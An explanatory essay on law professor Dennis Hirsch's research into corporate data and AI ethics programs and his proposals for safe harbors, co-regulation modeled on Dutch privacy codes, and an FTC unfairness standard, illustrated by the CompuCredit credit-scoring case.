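# Dennis Hirsch's proposals for law that encourages corporate AI and data ethics

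## What Hirsch means by data ethics, and what companies told him

Dennis Hirsch is a professor of law and of computer science at Ohio State University who studies how companies govern their own use of personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). Some companies do more than the law requires to limit the harm this use causes others. Hirsch has tried to find out why and how they do this, and he argues that lawmakers should build on their efforts. Since 2006 he has looked for ideas for regulating data use, first in US environmental policy and later in Dutch privacy codes and the US ban on unfair business practices.

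Hirsch came to data ethics from environmental law. His official biography, the Moritz College of Law's *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D*, lists articles on the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1998 onward and a 2006 article on what privacy regulation can learn from environmental law. It also lists a 2010 Fulbright professorship in Amsterdam, where he researched Dutch codes of conduct for data protection. He now directs the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), a partnership between four universities and a group of companies, sponsored by the National Science Foundation (NSF). In Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Guiding AI with values that protect us all*, he compared the harm that data and AI do to privacy and fairness with the pollution of the smokestack economy, and said the history of environmental law holds lessons for limiting that harm without crushing innovation.

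### The CompuCredit case

*Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) begins with CompuCredit, an Atlanta company that marketed and ran credit cards for people with poor credit records. The company wanted to predict which customers would stop paying their bills. According to the book, it compared past customers who had defaulted with those who had not, and found that the defaulters had used their cards far more often at pawnshops, massage parlors and marriage counselors. It then cut the credit limits of current customers who used their cards at the same kinds of businesses.

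The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued CompuCredit in June 2008. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) lists eight kinds of merchant that counted against a customer, including personal counselors, night clubs and tire repair shops. Cash advances also counted against customers, although CompuCredit advertised them as a benefit of the card. In some instances the company lowered a limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. Hirsch and his co-authors write that CompuCredit cut the limits in half, but the FTC alleged only that it "reduced" them. The figure of half comes from a separate practice, in which the company withheld 50% of the advertised credit from holders of the same card until the fourth month.

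The FTC charged CompuCredit with deception for promising credit of up to $3,250 without properly telling customers that some purchases would reduce it. When the case settled that December, the FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits to their accounts. That sum covered the whole case, including undisclosed fees on another card, and CompuCredit admitted no violation. If the company had prominently described its scoring model, this part of the case would have had little basis, and CompuCredit could have kept marking customers down for paying for marriage counseling.

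No law directly forbade that, and Hirsch and his co-authors do not say whether the company should have done it. Fewer defaults might let a lender offer cheaper credit to people who otherwise get none, and a lower limit can keep a struggling customer out of deeper debt. Yet the policy penalizes people for something most would call sensible, may discourage them from seeking counseling, and could hurt one race or sex more than another. Published principles of AI ethics do little to help a manager choose, because a principle such as "do good" supports both answers.

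### Data ethics as going beyond compliance

Hirsch calls work on such choices data ethics, a term he uses more narrowly than a philosopher would. In a short essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank on data policy, he explained that the companies he studied were doing more than the law required in order to reduce risk to individuals and society, rather than trying to follow a particular moral philosophy. In an interview for CyberWire's *The attempted insurrection, Congressional cybersecurity, and data ethics* (2021), he called this "beyond compliance risk mitigation for the algorithmic economy". "Beyond compliance" is a term from research on environmental management, where it describes, for example, a company that cuts its carbon emissions although no law requires it to. Data ethics management is the people, procedures and standards that a company uses to find and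 reduce harm from its data and AI beyond its legal duties. Since about 2023, Hirsch has called the same activity responsible AI management, or RAIM.

An advantage of this definition is that one can check a company's practices against the statutes. But what counts as data ethics then depends on the law. A bias audit, for example, is ordinary compliance in a state that requires one and data ethics elsewhere. A company also qualifies by going only slightly beyond the law, however much harm remains.

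Privacy law in the United States rests largely on notice and consent. A company tells people what data it collects and why, gives them some choice, and uses the data only for the purpose it named. Hirsch thinks this cannot protect people from predictive systems like CompuCredit's, because nobody can make a meaningful choice about data without knowing what a company can infer from it. In the CyberWire interview, he gave the example of the retailer Target, which inferred from purchase records which customers were pregnant. The women knew that Target had a record of their shopping but did not know that they were disclosing a pregnancy.

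In early 2005, CompuCredit added a sentence to the small print of one mailing, reserving the right to change credit limits based on "behavior scoring," among other things. The FTC alleged that customers would not notice or understand it. Even a customer who found the sentence would have had no way of knowing that a payment to a marriage counselor could affect their credit limit.

The managers whom Hirsch and colleagues interviewed added practical reasons. Companies often assemble a large data set before they know what they will look for in it, so they cannot name a purpose when they collect it. The company analyzing the data may never have dealt with the people it describes. US privacy law regulates some industries closely and others lightly, and it generally applies only to data that identify a person, but companies can build predictive models from records without names. Consent is also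 a poor defense against bias and growing inequality, because these harm whole groups and one person's choice does little to prevent them.

Hirsch calls privacy law essential, but he also wants further regulation that separates acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones. For predictive analytics, he has looked to the FTC's power over unfair practices to make that distinction. His account of what companies do in the meantime comes from two studies.

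### The study of 2017 to 2019

Hirsch and five colleagues from sociology, business, computer science and philosophy interviewed 23 people between September 2017 and March 2019, for 75 minutes on average. They started with prominent people in their own networks and asked each to suggest others. Some of the 23 managed data ethics inside companies, and others advised such companies as lawyers, consultants or think-tank staff. They then ran a survey between November 2019 and January 2020, which five trade associations and industry-funded think tanks sent to 246 member companies. Fifty-one responded, 24 of them in full, and the published results come from 31 who answered a question about their company's policies.

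Hirsch and his co-authors say they cannot make strong claims from this sample, which can show what some leading companies do but not how common the practice is. The companies had already chosen to join groups concerned with privacy, so the authors expect their findings to be rosier than a random sample's. About 30% of the core group had more than 40,000 employees. Most interviewees were senior, and a senior manager may know the policy without knowing whether engineers follow it. A gift from Facebook, now Meta, helped pay for the research. The book uses the company as a cautionary example more than once, but the gift deserves some weight because the study relies on companies' own accounts of themselves.

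Most interviewees gave strategic reasons for spending money on work that the law did not require. A prominent one was reputation, with business clients and employees as well as consumers. One manager said that individuals do not read privacy policies, but a business signing a contract worth millions reads every word. Another, at a Silicon Valley firm, worried about young engineers with progressive views who could easily find another job. A consultant described "reticence risk", in which a company with no procedure for deciding doubtful cases tends to refuse them all and so leaves much of the value of its data unused. Several interviewees saw a competitive advantage in products that treat customers well. A few cited the convictions of a founder or chief executive, but Hirsch told CyberWire that he saw idealism less than what he preferred to call "enlightened self-interest".

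The other large motive was future regulation. Some companies hoped to make new law unnecessary by showing that they could control the risks themselves. Others expected new law and wanted to shape it, or to prepare for it sooner and more cheaply than their competitors. The same consultant cautioned that many organizations will not invest in anything until they are forced to.

To explain these answers, Hirsch and colleagues borrow the idea of a "social license to operate" from research on pollution, factory conditions and human rights. The idea is that a company needs public acceptance to carry on its business, and can lose that acceptance even by acting legally. The researchers moved back and forth between the interviews and the literature until they found the explanation that fitted best, so the study gives the idea some plausibility but does not test it.

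The survey modestly supports it. More than 75% of respondents in industries that had faced critical media coverage of their data practices reported a policy on the risks of big data, compared with 40% in industries that had not. The survey had so few respondents that this difference is not statistically significant. Many of the policies also appeared in the same years as the coverage, so it is hard to say which came first.

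Another result fits less well with the idea that public anger directly guided companies' efforts. Eighty percent of respondents said that companies paid a great deal of attention to privacy risks, and nearly half said the same of discrimination. Manipulation received much less attention, and most respondents treated the loss of jobs to automation as irrelevant. Yet the best-known data scandal of the period involved manipulation. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters with political advertising. Hirsch and his co-authors call the result surprising and do not explain it.

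The social license is also limited because customers, reporters and employees can punish only what they know about. CompuCredit's scoring model, for example, was undisclosed until the FTC sued. Hirsch does not think reputation is enough. He told CyberWire that society needs a new kind of regulation for these technologies, and that the companies he had studied were probably not representative.

### The survey of 2023

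Four years after the last interviews, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz tried to reach far more people for *Responsible AI Management*. The International Association of Privacy Professionals emailed their survey to 35,000 subscribers in the United States, three think tanks sent it to their members, and the researchers also recruited through LinkedIn. Between February and July 2023 they collected 75 complete or nearly complete responses, about one for every 470 of the association's emails. Many recipients would not have qualified, since respondents had to work for a US-based company that used AI, know about its RAIM activities and be able to put a value on them. But those who responded were also unusual, in that four in five worked for companies with at least 1,000 employees and 45% worked in information technology, compared with 13% from technology and telecommunications in another survey of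 a similar pool of privacy professionals. The researchers acknowledge that companies with better-developed programs may have been more willing to respond.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, paid for this survey with an unrestricted gift. Company money also supports Hirsch's current work. According to the Moritz College of Law's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)*, the center has eleven industry members, including Meta and Cisco. A large company pays $50,000 for membership and two votes on the advisory board; a smaller one pays $25,000 for one vote. The NSF covers administration, while members fund the research and vote on which projects go ahead. Hirsch argues that companies know the technology and will apply the findings. Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern University's responsible AI practice, defended the arrangement in Northeastern Global News' *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s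 groundbreaking responsible AI center*. She said that companies name the problems and academics propose the research, so there is no reason to suspect industry influence. That may protect the findings, but members still help choose what is studied. The titles of the four projects for 2026–27 suggest that they deal with the security and auditing of AI agents and with ways to expand responsible AI inside companies. None appears to be about whether company programs reduce harm to the public.

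In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents called RAIM important or extremely important to their company. Only 29% said that the company had put it into practice to a large or very large extent, and 63% described its way of making ethical judgments as ad hoc, case by case, rather than systematic. The researchers also asked about particular activities:

| What the company does | Share of respondents |
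|---|---|
| Tracks new law and policy on AI | 94% |
| Has identified the main ways its AI might harm customers or others | 69% |
| Has made a specific person responsible for RAIM | 60% |
| Has adopted AI ethics principles | 59% |
| Has an internal AI ethics committee | 56% |
| Trains employees in RAIM | 37% |
| Requires suppliers or partners to follow RAIM policies | 27% |
| Measures its own RAIM performance | 25% |
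| Considers RAIM when it evaluates employees | 19% |
| Has an external advisory board | 13% |

More companies monitored their own legal risk than had worked out how their AI might hurt other people. Principles and committees were common, but three-quarters of the companies did not measure whether their efforts worked. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that a lack of reliable metrics may be one reason. The companies answered more than three years ago, in the months after ChatGPT's release, so the percentages have probably changed. The results are still striking because these companies ought to have been ahead of others.

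Every respondent said that the company got at least some value from RAIM, and nearly 40% said "a lot" or "a great deal". The researchers had admitted only people who felt able to put a value on the work, which makes these results less impressive. Respondents gave the highest ratings to better products, followed closely by competitive advantage and trust, and gave lower ratings to living up to corporate values. All these figures are managers' perceptions of benefit to the company. The researchers did not compare the benefit with the cost of a program or measure harm to anyone outside the company.

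The researchers asked separately about several ways in which RAIM might reduce legal and regulatory risk. Respondents rated it consistently higher for preparing the company for regulation and reducing its liability than for making regulation less likely or influencing its content, and the differences were statistically significant. These 2023 answers suggest that companies build programs because they expect regulation, not mainly to prevent it, as people often suspect of corporate self-regulation. Hirsch and his co-authors suggest that respondents may have come to see regulation as inevitable. The finding matters for legal policy because, if companies used voluntary programs mainly to prevent regulation, the programs would compete with legislation, and a legislature that relied on them would be helping companies avoid it.

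This would imply that the prospect of binding rules helps to keep voluntary work going, and that companies might welcome a law that gave them credit for it, such as a safe harbor for those that follow an approved standard. If companies stopped expecting regulation, one of their reasons to invest would weaken. The finding calls for some caution, because a manager may be reluctant to tell a university that the firm's ethics program is useful for holding off Congress, and a company can prepare for a law while lobbying against it. In the earlier interviews, companies openly named heading off regulation as one of their hopes, but the two groups of respondents differ too much to show that attitudes changed.

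*Business Data Ethics*, which Hirsch co-wrote, concludes that current practice "is not the same as best practice" but is the starting point for legislation. Legislators who know how companies already spot and decide these cases can write rules that companies are able to carry out. On Hirsch's own evidence, copying current practice into law would be a mistake, because most of the companies in the 2023 survey decided case by case and few checked the results. The book therefore calls for research into which methods work best and which hardly work at all, so that the good ones can go into standards, codes of practice and laws.

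## Codes of conduct and safe harbors as rewards for good practice

A law can reward good practice by relaxing some of its rules for a company that promises better results overall. It can also treat companies that follow an approved code as compliant, an arrangement known as a safe harbor. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried relaxing rules in the 1990s under Project XL. The Netherlands began approving privacy codes in 1989, and Hirsch based his recommendations for American safe harbors on the Dutch experience.

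### Project XL

In March 1995 President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced 25 changes to environmental regulation. One reason, according to Lund's *Project XL*, was that some pollution problems had persisted despite vigorous laws. Project XL, short for "eXcellence and Leadership", became the flagship of this effort. EPA (2000) described the bargain as "regulatory flexibility in exchange for superior environmental performance".

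One agreement concerned Andersen Corporation, a Minnesota window maker whose coatings and wood preservatives gave off volatile organic compounds, which contribute to smog. The EPA planned to let Andersen raise production without a review each time its emissions of these compounds changed. In return, the company had to keep emissions below a set amount per unit of production and below a cap for the whole facility.

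Mintz (2001), in *Whither Environmental Reform?*, reported a debate about the program among people who knew it well. John Walke, a former EPA lawyer who had joined an environmental group, recalled a staff saying, "if it ain't illegal it ain't XL!" He said the EPA had rejected most early proposals as too weak but had later approved poor ones to reach Gore's target of 50 projects. David Spence of the University of Texas thought the program could bring real environmental gains. He blamed its disappointing results on opponents inside the agency, who in his view demanded such a large benefit that few applicants could qualify.

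Nobody could settle the argument with data. Walke said that the EPA had published nothing showing measurable success, and the economist Jan Mazurek said that the agency had discouraged her former institute from evaluating the program independently. Mintz sided with the critics, including Steinzor, who in *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (1996) called the program "a regulatory free-for-all" in which companies asked for long lists of unrelated exemptions.

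Project XL also lacked a sound legal basis, so the EPA could not assure a company that its agreement would survive a lawsuit from an environmental group. Few small companies would take that risk, given what an agreement cost. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999), a survey of 11 projects, put the average fixed cost of setting one up at more than $450,000 per firm.

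The debaters contrasted Project XL with the acid rain emissions trading program, which most of them considered more successful. Congress had authorized that program from the start, and the EPA required power plants to measure their emissions continuously. Data regulators can obtain similar legal authority, but they have no comparable way to measure harm to privacy.

### From pollution to privacy

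In *Protecting the Inner Environment*, Hirsch (2006) used his comparison between data and pollution to adapt several strategies from environmental regulation to privacy. A company that profits from personal data, like a factory with a smokestack, can leave other people to bear the harm. Hirsch made the same comparison in a book chapter, *Is Privacy Regulation the Environmental Law of the Information Age?* (2006).

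Yet Hirsch does not think privacy law should simply copy the traditional remedy for pollution, in which government writes detailed rules and enforces them. *In Search of the Holy Grail*, a 2013 paper that draws on the 2006 article, explains that this kind of regulation can work well for dangerous activities that change slowly, such as factories releasing toxic pollutants. But data businesses change so fast that officials struggle to learn enough about them to write sensible rules, and the rules may be out of date soon after they take effect.

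Self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, can move faster. But Hirsch expects companies to write lenient rules, and trade associations to hesitate to punish the members who fund them. Self-regulation also gives companies no legal protection. In 2000 a business group, the International Commerce Exchange, drafted a privacy code that it hoped would let companies send Europeans' data anywhere in the world. The code never obtained European approval, and few companies adopted it.

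*The Law and Policy of Online Privacy* (Hirsch, 2011) presented co-regulation as a possible way out of the American stalemate between supporters of legislation and supporters of self-regulation. Under co-regulation, government sets broad requirements, industry drafts the detailed rules, and a regulator approves and enforces them. The hope is to combine industry's knowledge with government's concern for the public. European Union countries had been building this method into their privacy laws since 1995, but American legal scholars had paid it little attention.

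Co-regulation belongs to a family of theories called new governance, in which government shares rule-making and oversight with companies and others. Supporters such as the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman argue that ordinary rulemaking is too much like a lawsuit, because each side takes an extreme position and withholds information that its opponents might use. For example, a company may know a cheap way to reduce a harm but keep quiet because it is arguing that regulation would cost too much. Supporters expect people to be franker when they meet regularly to solve a common problem, and companies to obey rules more readily when they helped write them.

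Skeptics expect companies to use the same meetings to win lenient rules from less informed officials. In *Going Dutch?*, Hirsch (2013) concluded that theory could not settle the disagreement and looked at what had happened in the Netherlands.

### How a Dutch code took effect

In the spring of 2010 Hirsch interviewed 26 regulators, industry representatives, privacy advocates and academics. The Dutch Data Protection Authority let him meet one commissioner but no other current staff, so he relied heavily on former officials. He studied five of the twenty codes in depth. They covered banks, drug companies, private investigators, direct marketers and trade information bureaus, which produce credit ratings and help creditors collect debts. He chose these codes partly because they were among the most developed, so the typical code may have been worse. Many of the people he interviewed had negotiated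 the codes themselves, so they had some reason to think well of them.

Dutch privacy statutes of 1989 and 2000 set out broad principles. For example, a company could use personal data only for purposes compatible with its original reason for collecting them. The statutes did not make clear whether a company that owned both a bank and an insurer could use the bank's customer records to sell insurance, and the regulator could not issue binding regulations. Instead, the law let each industry draft a code explaining how the statute applied to its work.

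A trade association usually wrote the draft. The bankers' association gave the job to a committee of mostly lawyers. The association then negotiated the text with the regulator, which had to reach a preliminary decision within 13 weeks of a formal application. Because that was far too short, the two sides did most of their bargaining before the association applied. A former official recalled that this could take ten or twenty meetings over three or four years, and the banks needed five years.

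The regulator then published a draft decision and gave the public six weeks to comment. By then the regulator had usually committed to the text, and few people responded. If it found that the code properly applied the statute, it approved the code for five years. Opponents could challenge the approval in court.

Approval created a safe harbor, in that the regulator treated companies that followed the code as complying with the statute. It treated companies that signed up and then broke the code as violating the statute. Courts could interpret the statute differently, but in several cases they adopted the code's interpretation. In a 2007 case, a private investigator had driven past a man's home every three hours for four days to check whether he was as badly injured as he had told his insurer. The court held that this did not violate the man's privacy rights, largely because the investigator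 had followed the industry's code.

Dutch companies earned this protection by obeying the law as their code interpreted it. Unlike companies in Project XL, they did not have to go beyond compliance. A safe harbor therefore rewards voluntary effort only if the code requires more than the statute or recognizes good management that the statute does not mention.

### What the negotiations achieved

Hirsch found several cases in which negotiation produced more workable rules. For example, the statute required companies to tell people before collecting information about them, which would have made private investigation almost impossible. The private investigators' code let them give notice afterward. While negotiating that code, the investigators let officials test the draft against real client files, although both sides knew the files would probably reveal violations. A former official said the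 investigators agreed because the talks had built personal trust.

The banks wanted to use customer records for marketing. After some argument, the two sides found that the regulator mainly objected to profiles of individual customers, while the banks needed only to know what types of customer might buy a product. The code therefore allowed analysis of aggregate data. The regulator also let Rabobank, a cooperative bank, file a single notice about its data processing on behalf of hundreds of member banks, which saved a lot of paperwork.

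Companies also learned about their own use of data by drafting a code. A lead drafter of the banking code said that the banks had to find out what data they used, how they used it and who used it. Previously, they had paid little attention to what happened in their back offices.

When the regulator investigated the trade information bureaus, it discovered that lawyers and bailiffs were unlawfully giving them personal information in exchange for other information useful in collecting debts. Nobody had mentioned this while negotiating the industry's code. Hirsch concluded that regulators who negotiate codes should also investigate on their own.

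### Industry influence and weak rules

Hirsch wrote *Going Dutch?* while American policymakers were considering similar safe harbors for privacy. Three bills before Congress and a 2012 White House policy paper proposed broad privacy duties and would have let private organizations draft codes. The FTC would approve a code if it protected people at least as well as the statute, and could act against a company that joined a code and then broke its rules. None of the bills became law. Hirsch supported the approach but wanted to change its design, because the Dutch record had partly confirmed the skeptics' fears.

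Skeptics most fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The private investigators came closest to achieving it. Employers who hired them to investigate an employee often did not want an employee who proved innocent to find out about the investigation. The regulator agreed to let the employer take over the duty to tell the employee, and nobody had to check that the employer did so. A former official who had negotiated the code told Hirsch he always knew this was "a very weak point".

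The regulator was firmer with the trade information bureaus. It insisted that they get a person's consent before asking others, such as a landlord or employer, about that person's finances. The industry refused, talks broke down and the code expired. Hirsch's appendix records a renewed code in 2011 but does not show which side conceded. He concluded that industry sometimes had too much influence, but he found no full-scale capture. He added that an agency that oversees many industries is harder for any one of them to dominate.

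That conclusion is fair, but the interviews show only that the regulator bargained hard, not whether the codes were weaker than rules it would have written itself. The same former official complained that industry always had the initiative, because it wrote the first draft and the regulator could only react. Comparing the Dutch codes with rules that regulators had written in other European countries, as Hirsch suggested, would help show how much the regulator gave away.

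Hirsch's main remedy was to involve consumer and privacy groups. The 1989 Dutch law had required industry to consult them, but Parliament dropped the requirement in 2000 because there were too few groups to consult. At least one group did take part, a privacy foundation that his appendix names as a partner in eight of the early codes. He expected the United States, with its many well-funded advocates, to do better.

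Dutch officials warned Hirsch that companies would stop speaking frankly if advocates were in the room. He therefore recommended a Dutch lawyer's idea that industry and government first agree on a tentative draft code, then bring in outside groups before the regulator committed itself publicly. The groups could not veto the draft but could complain to policymakers or the press. This would give them more influence than a late comment period would, although they would still be reacting to a deal between industry and government.

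A strict code can also cause problems. The drug industry's code protected consumer data more than the statute required, and the regulator was puzzled but did not object. Someone commenting on the draft then complained that the extra rules would be harder for foreign companies to follow than for Dutch ones. An official later suspected that the industry had intended this. This is a single anecdote, but it matters for any law that rewards companies for going beyond compliance, because an established company may favor a high standard that its competitors cannot afford to meet. Hirsch proposed including newer and smaller companies in the drafting and asking the FTC's competition staff to review the codes.

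### Compliance and free riders

Trade associations were keen to discipline small, disreputable firms, which one representative called "cowboys", because a scandal could hurt the whole industry. They were much less interested in checking their established members. Most associations waited for complaints, but few people know enough to complain about how companies use their data. The trade information bureaus had received six complaints since 2003. The banking association's lawyer answered "we don't know" when Hirsch asked whether banks were following their code.

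The only thorough study of compliance covered the private investigators. The Ministry of Justice commissioned it in 2004 after a series of complaints. It found that investigators broke the rule requiring the least intrusive method in more than half of their cases. They also failed nearly two-thirds of the time to conduct interviews in pairs and record them, as the rules required. They did particularly badly at informing innocent employees, the duty that the regulator had let them pass to employers. These results come from one industry that had already attracted complaints, so they may exaggerate the general problem. Still, they show that helping to write the rules did not ensure that investigators followed them.

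The regulator could not fill the gap because, according to a former official, it had fewer than 100 employees for the whole economy and no power to impose large fines. Hirsch recommended that American safe harbors require independent audits at the companies' expense. The Dutch investigators' association had adopted such audits after the ministry's study, and a company that failed one could lose its membership. Hirsch thought it too early to judge the results. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to fail it, so the audits' reliability would depend heavily on how strictly the regulator approved and supervised auditors.

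Voluntary codes also invite free riding. If most of an industry adopts a code, a company that doesn't may benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for the improvements. The investigators' association solved this by persuading the Ministry of Justice to make the code a condition of the license that every investigator needed. This ended the free riding, but it also turned the voluntary code into binding law.

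### Why companies might not join

The Dutch codes did not adapt to new technology as quickly as the White House paper had said codes would. Industries seldom revised a code during its five-year term, and most codes expired before anyone had agreed on a replacement. The financial industry's code lapsed for two years. Negotiation had been so exhausting that neither side wanted to start again. Hirsch suggested that the negotiators keep meeting after approval to discuss improvements, but he admitted that it was hard to make codes more adaptable without weakening accountability.

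Companies also need a reason to pay for this work. The Dutch industries joined mainly to find out what a vague law required, though some also hoped to prevent stricter rules. Hirsch therefore advised Congress to pass a general privacy statute first. The White House had called for codes even without one, but he doubted that many companies would spend years developing them when there was no statute to interpret. The legal scholar Ira Rubinstein, whose 2010 article on moving beyond voluntary codes Hirsch cites, also wanted a statute with a safe harbor. Like Rubinstein, Hirsch suggested public recognition for companies that joined, perhaps through a logo.

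Hirsch also wanted each code to cover one industry and all the statute's requirements. The American proposals allowed codes for companies of every kind, which he thought would waste the main advantage of negotiation, detailed knowledge of a particular business. He observed that the broad safe harbor programs already in place under the US children's privacy law had done little to tailor the rules and tended to ask government for information rather than provide it.

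The *Holy Grail* paper extended the idea across borders. International programs at the time relied on codes for individual companies, which Hirsch considered impractical for most firms and expensive for governments to supervise. If an entire industry drafted one code and regulators in several regions approved it, companies in that industry could follow the same rules around the world. This would reduce each company's costs, but the industry would have to satisfy several regulators, and the Dutch banks had needed five years to satisfy one.

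It is uncertain whether the Dutch method would work in the United States. Several people told Hirsch that it suited a country where neighbors had long cooperated to keep out the sea. American companies, advocates and officials are more used to fighting each other. Hirsch thought this conflict might help, because strong advocates could resist industry, provided everyone could still cooperate enough to finish a code. He concluded that the United States would have to try the method to find out.

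Hirsch made these recommendations for personal data, and *Going Dutch?* does not propose a safe harbor for AI. Applying them to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one, because AI also changes quickly and its developers know more about it than officials do. The problems with compliance would probably arise with AI too. Few companies in his 2023 survey measured their own performance, so a regulator that granted companies protection without an independent audit would have little idea whether they deserved it.

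## An unfairness standard as the legal minimum

Companies that do not join a safe harbor have to obey only the underlying law, which in the United States has mostly meant notice and consent. In *That's Unfair! Or is it?* (2015), Hirsch proposed a firmer minimum, arguing that the FTC could use its existing power over unfair business practices to separate acceptable uses of big data from unacceptable ones.

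He used the term "big data" to mean finding correlations in large data sets and making predictions from them. In *Data Ethics* (2019), an article for risk managers, he wrote that the analysis of big data includes machine learning and many forms of AI. His proposal therefore covers AI that makes predictions about people, but he did not write it with chatbots in mind.

### From consent to public protection

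Hirsch developed the argument in *From Individual Control to Social Protection* (2020). Because he thought consent could not protect people from predictive systems, he wanted public authorities to set substantive standards. These would allow or forbid a use of data regardless of what the customer had agreed to.

Hirsch evaluated several replacements for consent that other scholars had proposed. Jack Balkin would treat companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty like a doctor's or lawyer's. Helen Nissenbaum would judge a use of data by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Danielle Citron wanted people to have fair procedures for challenging automated decisions, and Craig Mundie wanted to regulate how companies use data rather than how they collect it.

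Hirsch preferred the unfairness authority because it was comprehensive and politically legitimate and required no new legislation. A fiduciary duty would probably need a new statute, and it fits poorly when the company analyzing the data has never dealt with the people the data describes.

Mark MacCarthy had already suggested using the unfairness authority for privacy. He would have banned discrimination against legally protected groups but left most other harms from data mining to customer consent. Hirsch instead wanted the FTC to weigh the costs and benefits of every use that injures privacy or equality.

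Hirsch thought companies needed an unfairness standard as much as their customers did. Many were struggling to decide which uses were acceptable, and a 2014 White House report had raised the question without offering a way to answer it. He feared that if nobody dealt with the harms, a public backlash could hold the industry back for decades.

### Applying the test to CompuCredit

The FTC has mostly used its power over deception, as it did against CompuCredit. Unfairness concerns the practice itself. Under the FTC Act, the agency can declare a practice unfair only if all of the following are true:

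- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Hirsch mentioned CompuCredit's scoring model in the 2015 article but did not apply the test to it. Some of the injury would have been easy to show, because customers lost credit and some paid fees as a result. Hirsch considered reduced access to loans neither trivial nor speculative, so he would probably have called this injury substantial. Customers who never came near their old credit limit lost less, however.

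The indignity of losing credit for seeing a marriage counselor is harder to count, as is the harm to someone who avoids counseling to protect a credit limit. Hirsch concluded that the privacy harms of big data are substantial too, but his argument concerned lost jobs, loans and housing. In a footnote, he acknowledged a dispute about purely emotional harm. The FTC and its former official Howard Beales had said such harm does not count, while MacCarthy would count it if a reasonable person considered it genuine.

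Customers could hardly avoid a penalty they did not know about. But if CompuCredit had printed the list of disfavored merchants prominently on every statement, a customer could have paid the counselor by check, and the FTC would have had a weaker case. Clear disclosure might therefore have made the practice lawful, which would bring back much of the notice-and-consent system that Hirsch wanted to leave behind. He argued that few consumers can understand how companies analyze their data. This argument is persuasive for a model with thousands of variables, but less so for a list of eight kinds of merchant.

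Comparing costs and benefits is the most uncertain part. CompuCredit could have argued that fewer defaults meant cheaper credit for everyone else. To assess that argument, the FTC would have needed to know how much the merchant data improved the company's predictions, how many reliable customers lost credit, and whether the company passed on any savings. It might also have asked whether missed payments alone would have predicted defaults nearly as well. Even with good figures, a problem would remain, because small savings for many customers could outweigh a serious loss to the few who needed counseling.

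Hirsch wanted the commissioners to look to "established public policies" rather than personal opinion to settle such questions. The FTC Act lets them consider these policies as evidence, and the ones he listed as most relevant to data included constitutional doctrines of privacy and equal protection, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, civil rights laws on employment, housing and credit, and the FTC's own precedents. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. The FTC might have cited that policy against penalizing customers for marriage counseling, though seeing a counselor is not a marital status. The list included no similar policy against penalizing them for tire repairs.

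The list also helps least with the cases Hirsch considered hardest. He imagined a lender that refuses loans to people who are likely to have a heart attack. Disability law does not protect them, because they are not yet ill. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, also on his list, shows that Congress objected to judging people by some illnesses they might never develop. But the Act could equally mean that Congress deliberately stopped at genetic information.

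Hirsch somewhat overstated how much these policies constrain the agency. He wrote that the FTC must rely on them, but under the provision he quoted, it only "may consider" them and cannot make them the primary basis for its decision. Two commissioners could consider the same policies and reach opposite conclusions about CompuCredit.

### A question for companies to ask

Hirsch expected months or years to pass before the FTC regulated big data comprehensively, and he suggested that companies apply the unfairness test to themselves in the meantime. Two think tanks had already published methods for weighing the risks and benefits of a data project. Hirsch thought the unfairness test had the advantage of resting on legal precedent, but said someone still had to organize the relevant policies into a framework companies could use.

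A manager at CompuCredit would have had to ask who would lose credit, whether those people could foresee it, and whether the company could get the same benefit with less harm. These questions are more useful than asking whether the model does good. They could also make decisions somewhat more consistent at companies that decide such matters case by case, as most companies in Hirsch's 2023 survey did. But the manager would be weighing the company's profits against other people's losses, and might well overestimate the benefits.

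Hirsch argued that companies could use the test to guide their decisions and reduce their risk. It is an inference that the threat of an unfairness case would lead them to build ethics programs. His evidence makes this plausible, since respondents in 2023 valued those programs for reducing liability and preparing for regulation. In the preface to *Business Data Ethics*, Hirsch and colleagues wrote more broadly that law "depends on, and seeks to motivate" responsible management by companies, but they were discussing new laws on AI and advanced analytics, not the unfairness authority.

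In a 2019 article for risk managers, Hirsch urged companies to go beyond the law to protect their customers and their reputations, and he did not mention unfairness. The article's title is similar to that of his talk "Corporate Data Ethics: Risk Management for the Big Data Economy", which the agenda of an FTC (2018) hearing lists for November 6 of that year.

An unfairness standard would also change what counts as going beyond compliance. If the FTC enforced it against harmful predictions, a company that removed marriage counseling as a factor in its model might only be obeying the law. Data ethics would then cover the harm that the test permits, which could still be a great deal. This includes injuries that customers could have avoided with some effort and injuries outweighed by benefits to other people.

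### The Algorithmic Fairness Act of 2020

Hirsch's 2020 article was "one of the inspirations" for the Algorithmic Fairness Act, according to the Moritz College of Law. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill on December 17, 2020. LegiList's *Algorithmic Fairness Act of 2020* (2020) summarizes it as covering companies that use machine learning and similar techniques to decide who gets access to education, employment, housing, health insurance and other services.

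The senator's office described the bill's main provisions in *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms* (2020). The bill directed the FTC to study algorithmic decisions and to use its unfairness authority to stop companies from acting on unfair ones. Companies would have had to keep an audit trail for each decision, recording the data, the method, how they created and trained the algorithm, and the result. They would also have had to tell consumers about the decision, show them the information behind it and let them correct the data. The bill would also have funded research and set up a program to reward fair, accountable and transparent uses of data analytics.

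The audit trail would have addressed a serious weakness in relying on the unfairness authority alone. Hirsch observed in 2015 that companies often keep their predictive models secret. The FTC cannot weigh the harms and benefits of a model it knows nothing about. The right to correct data would have done less for CompuCredit's customers, because the record of their visits to a marriage counselor was accurate.

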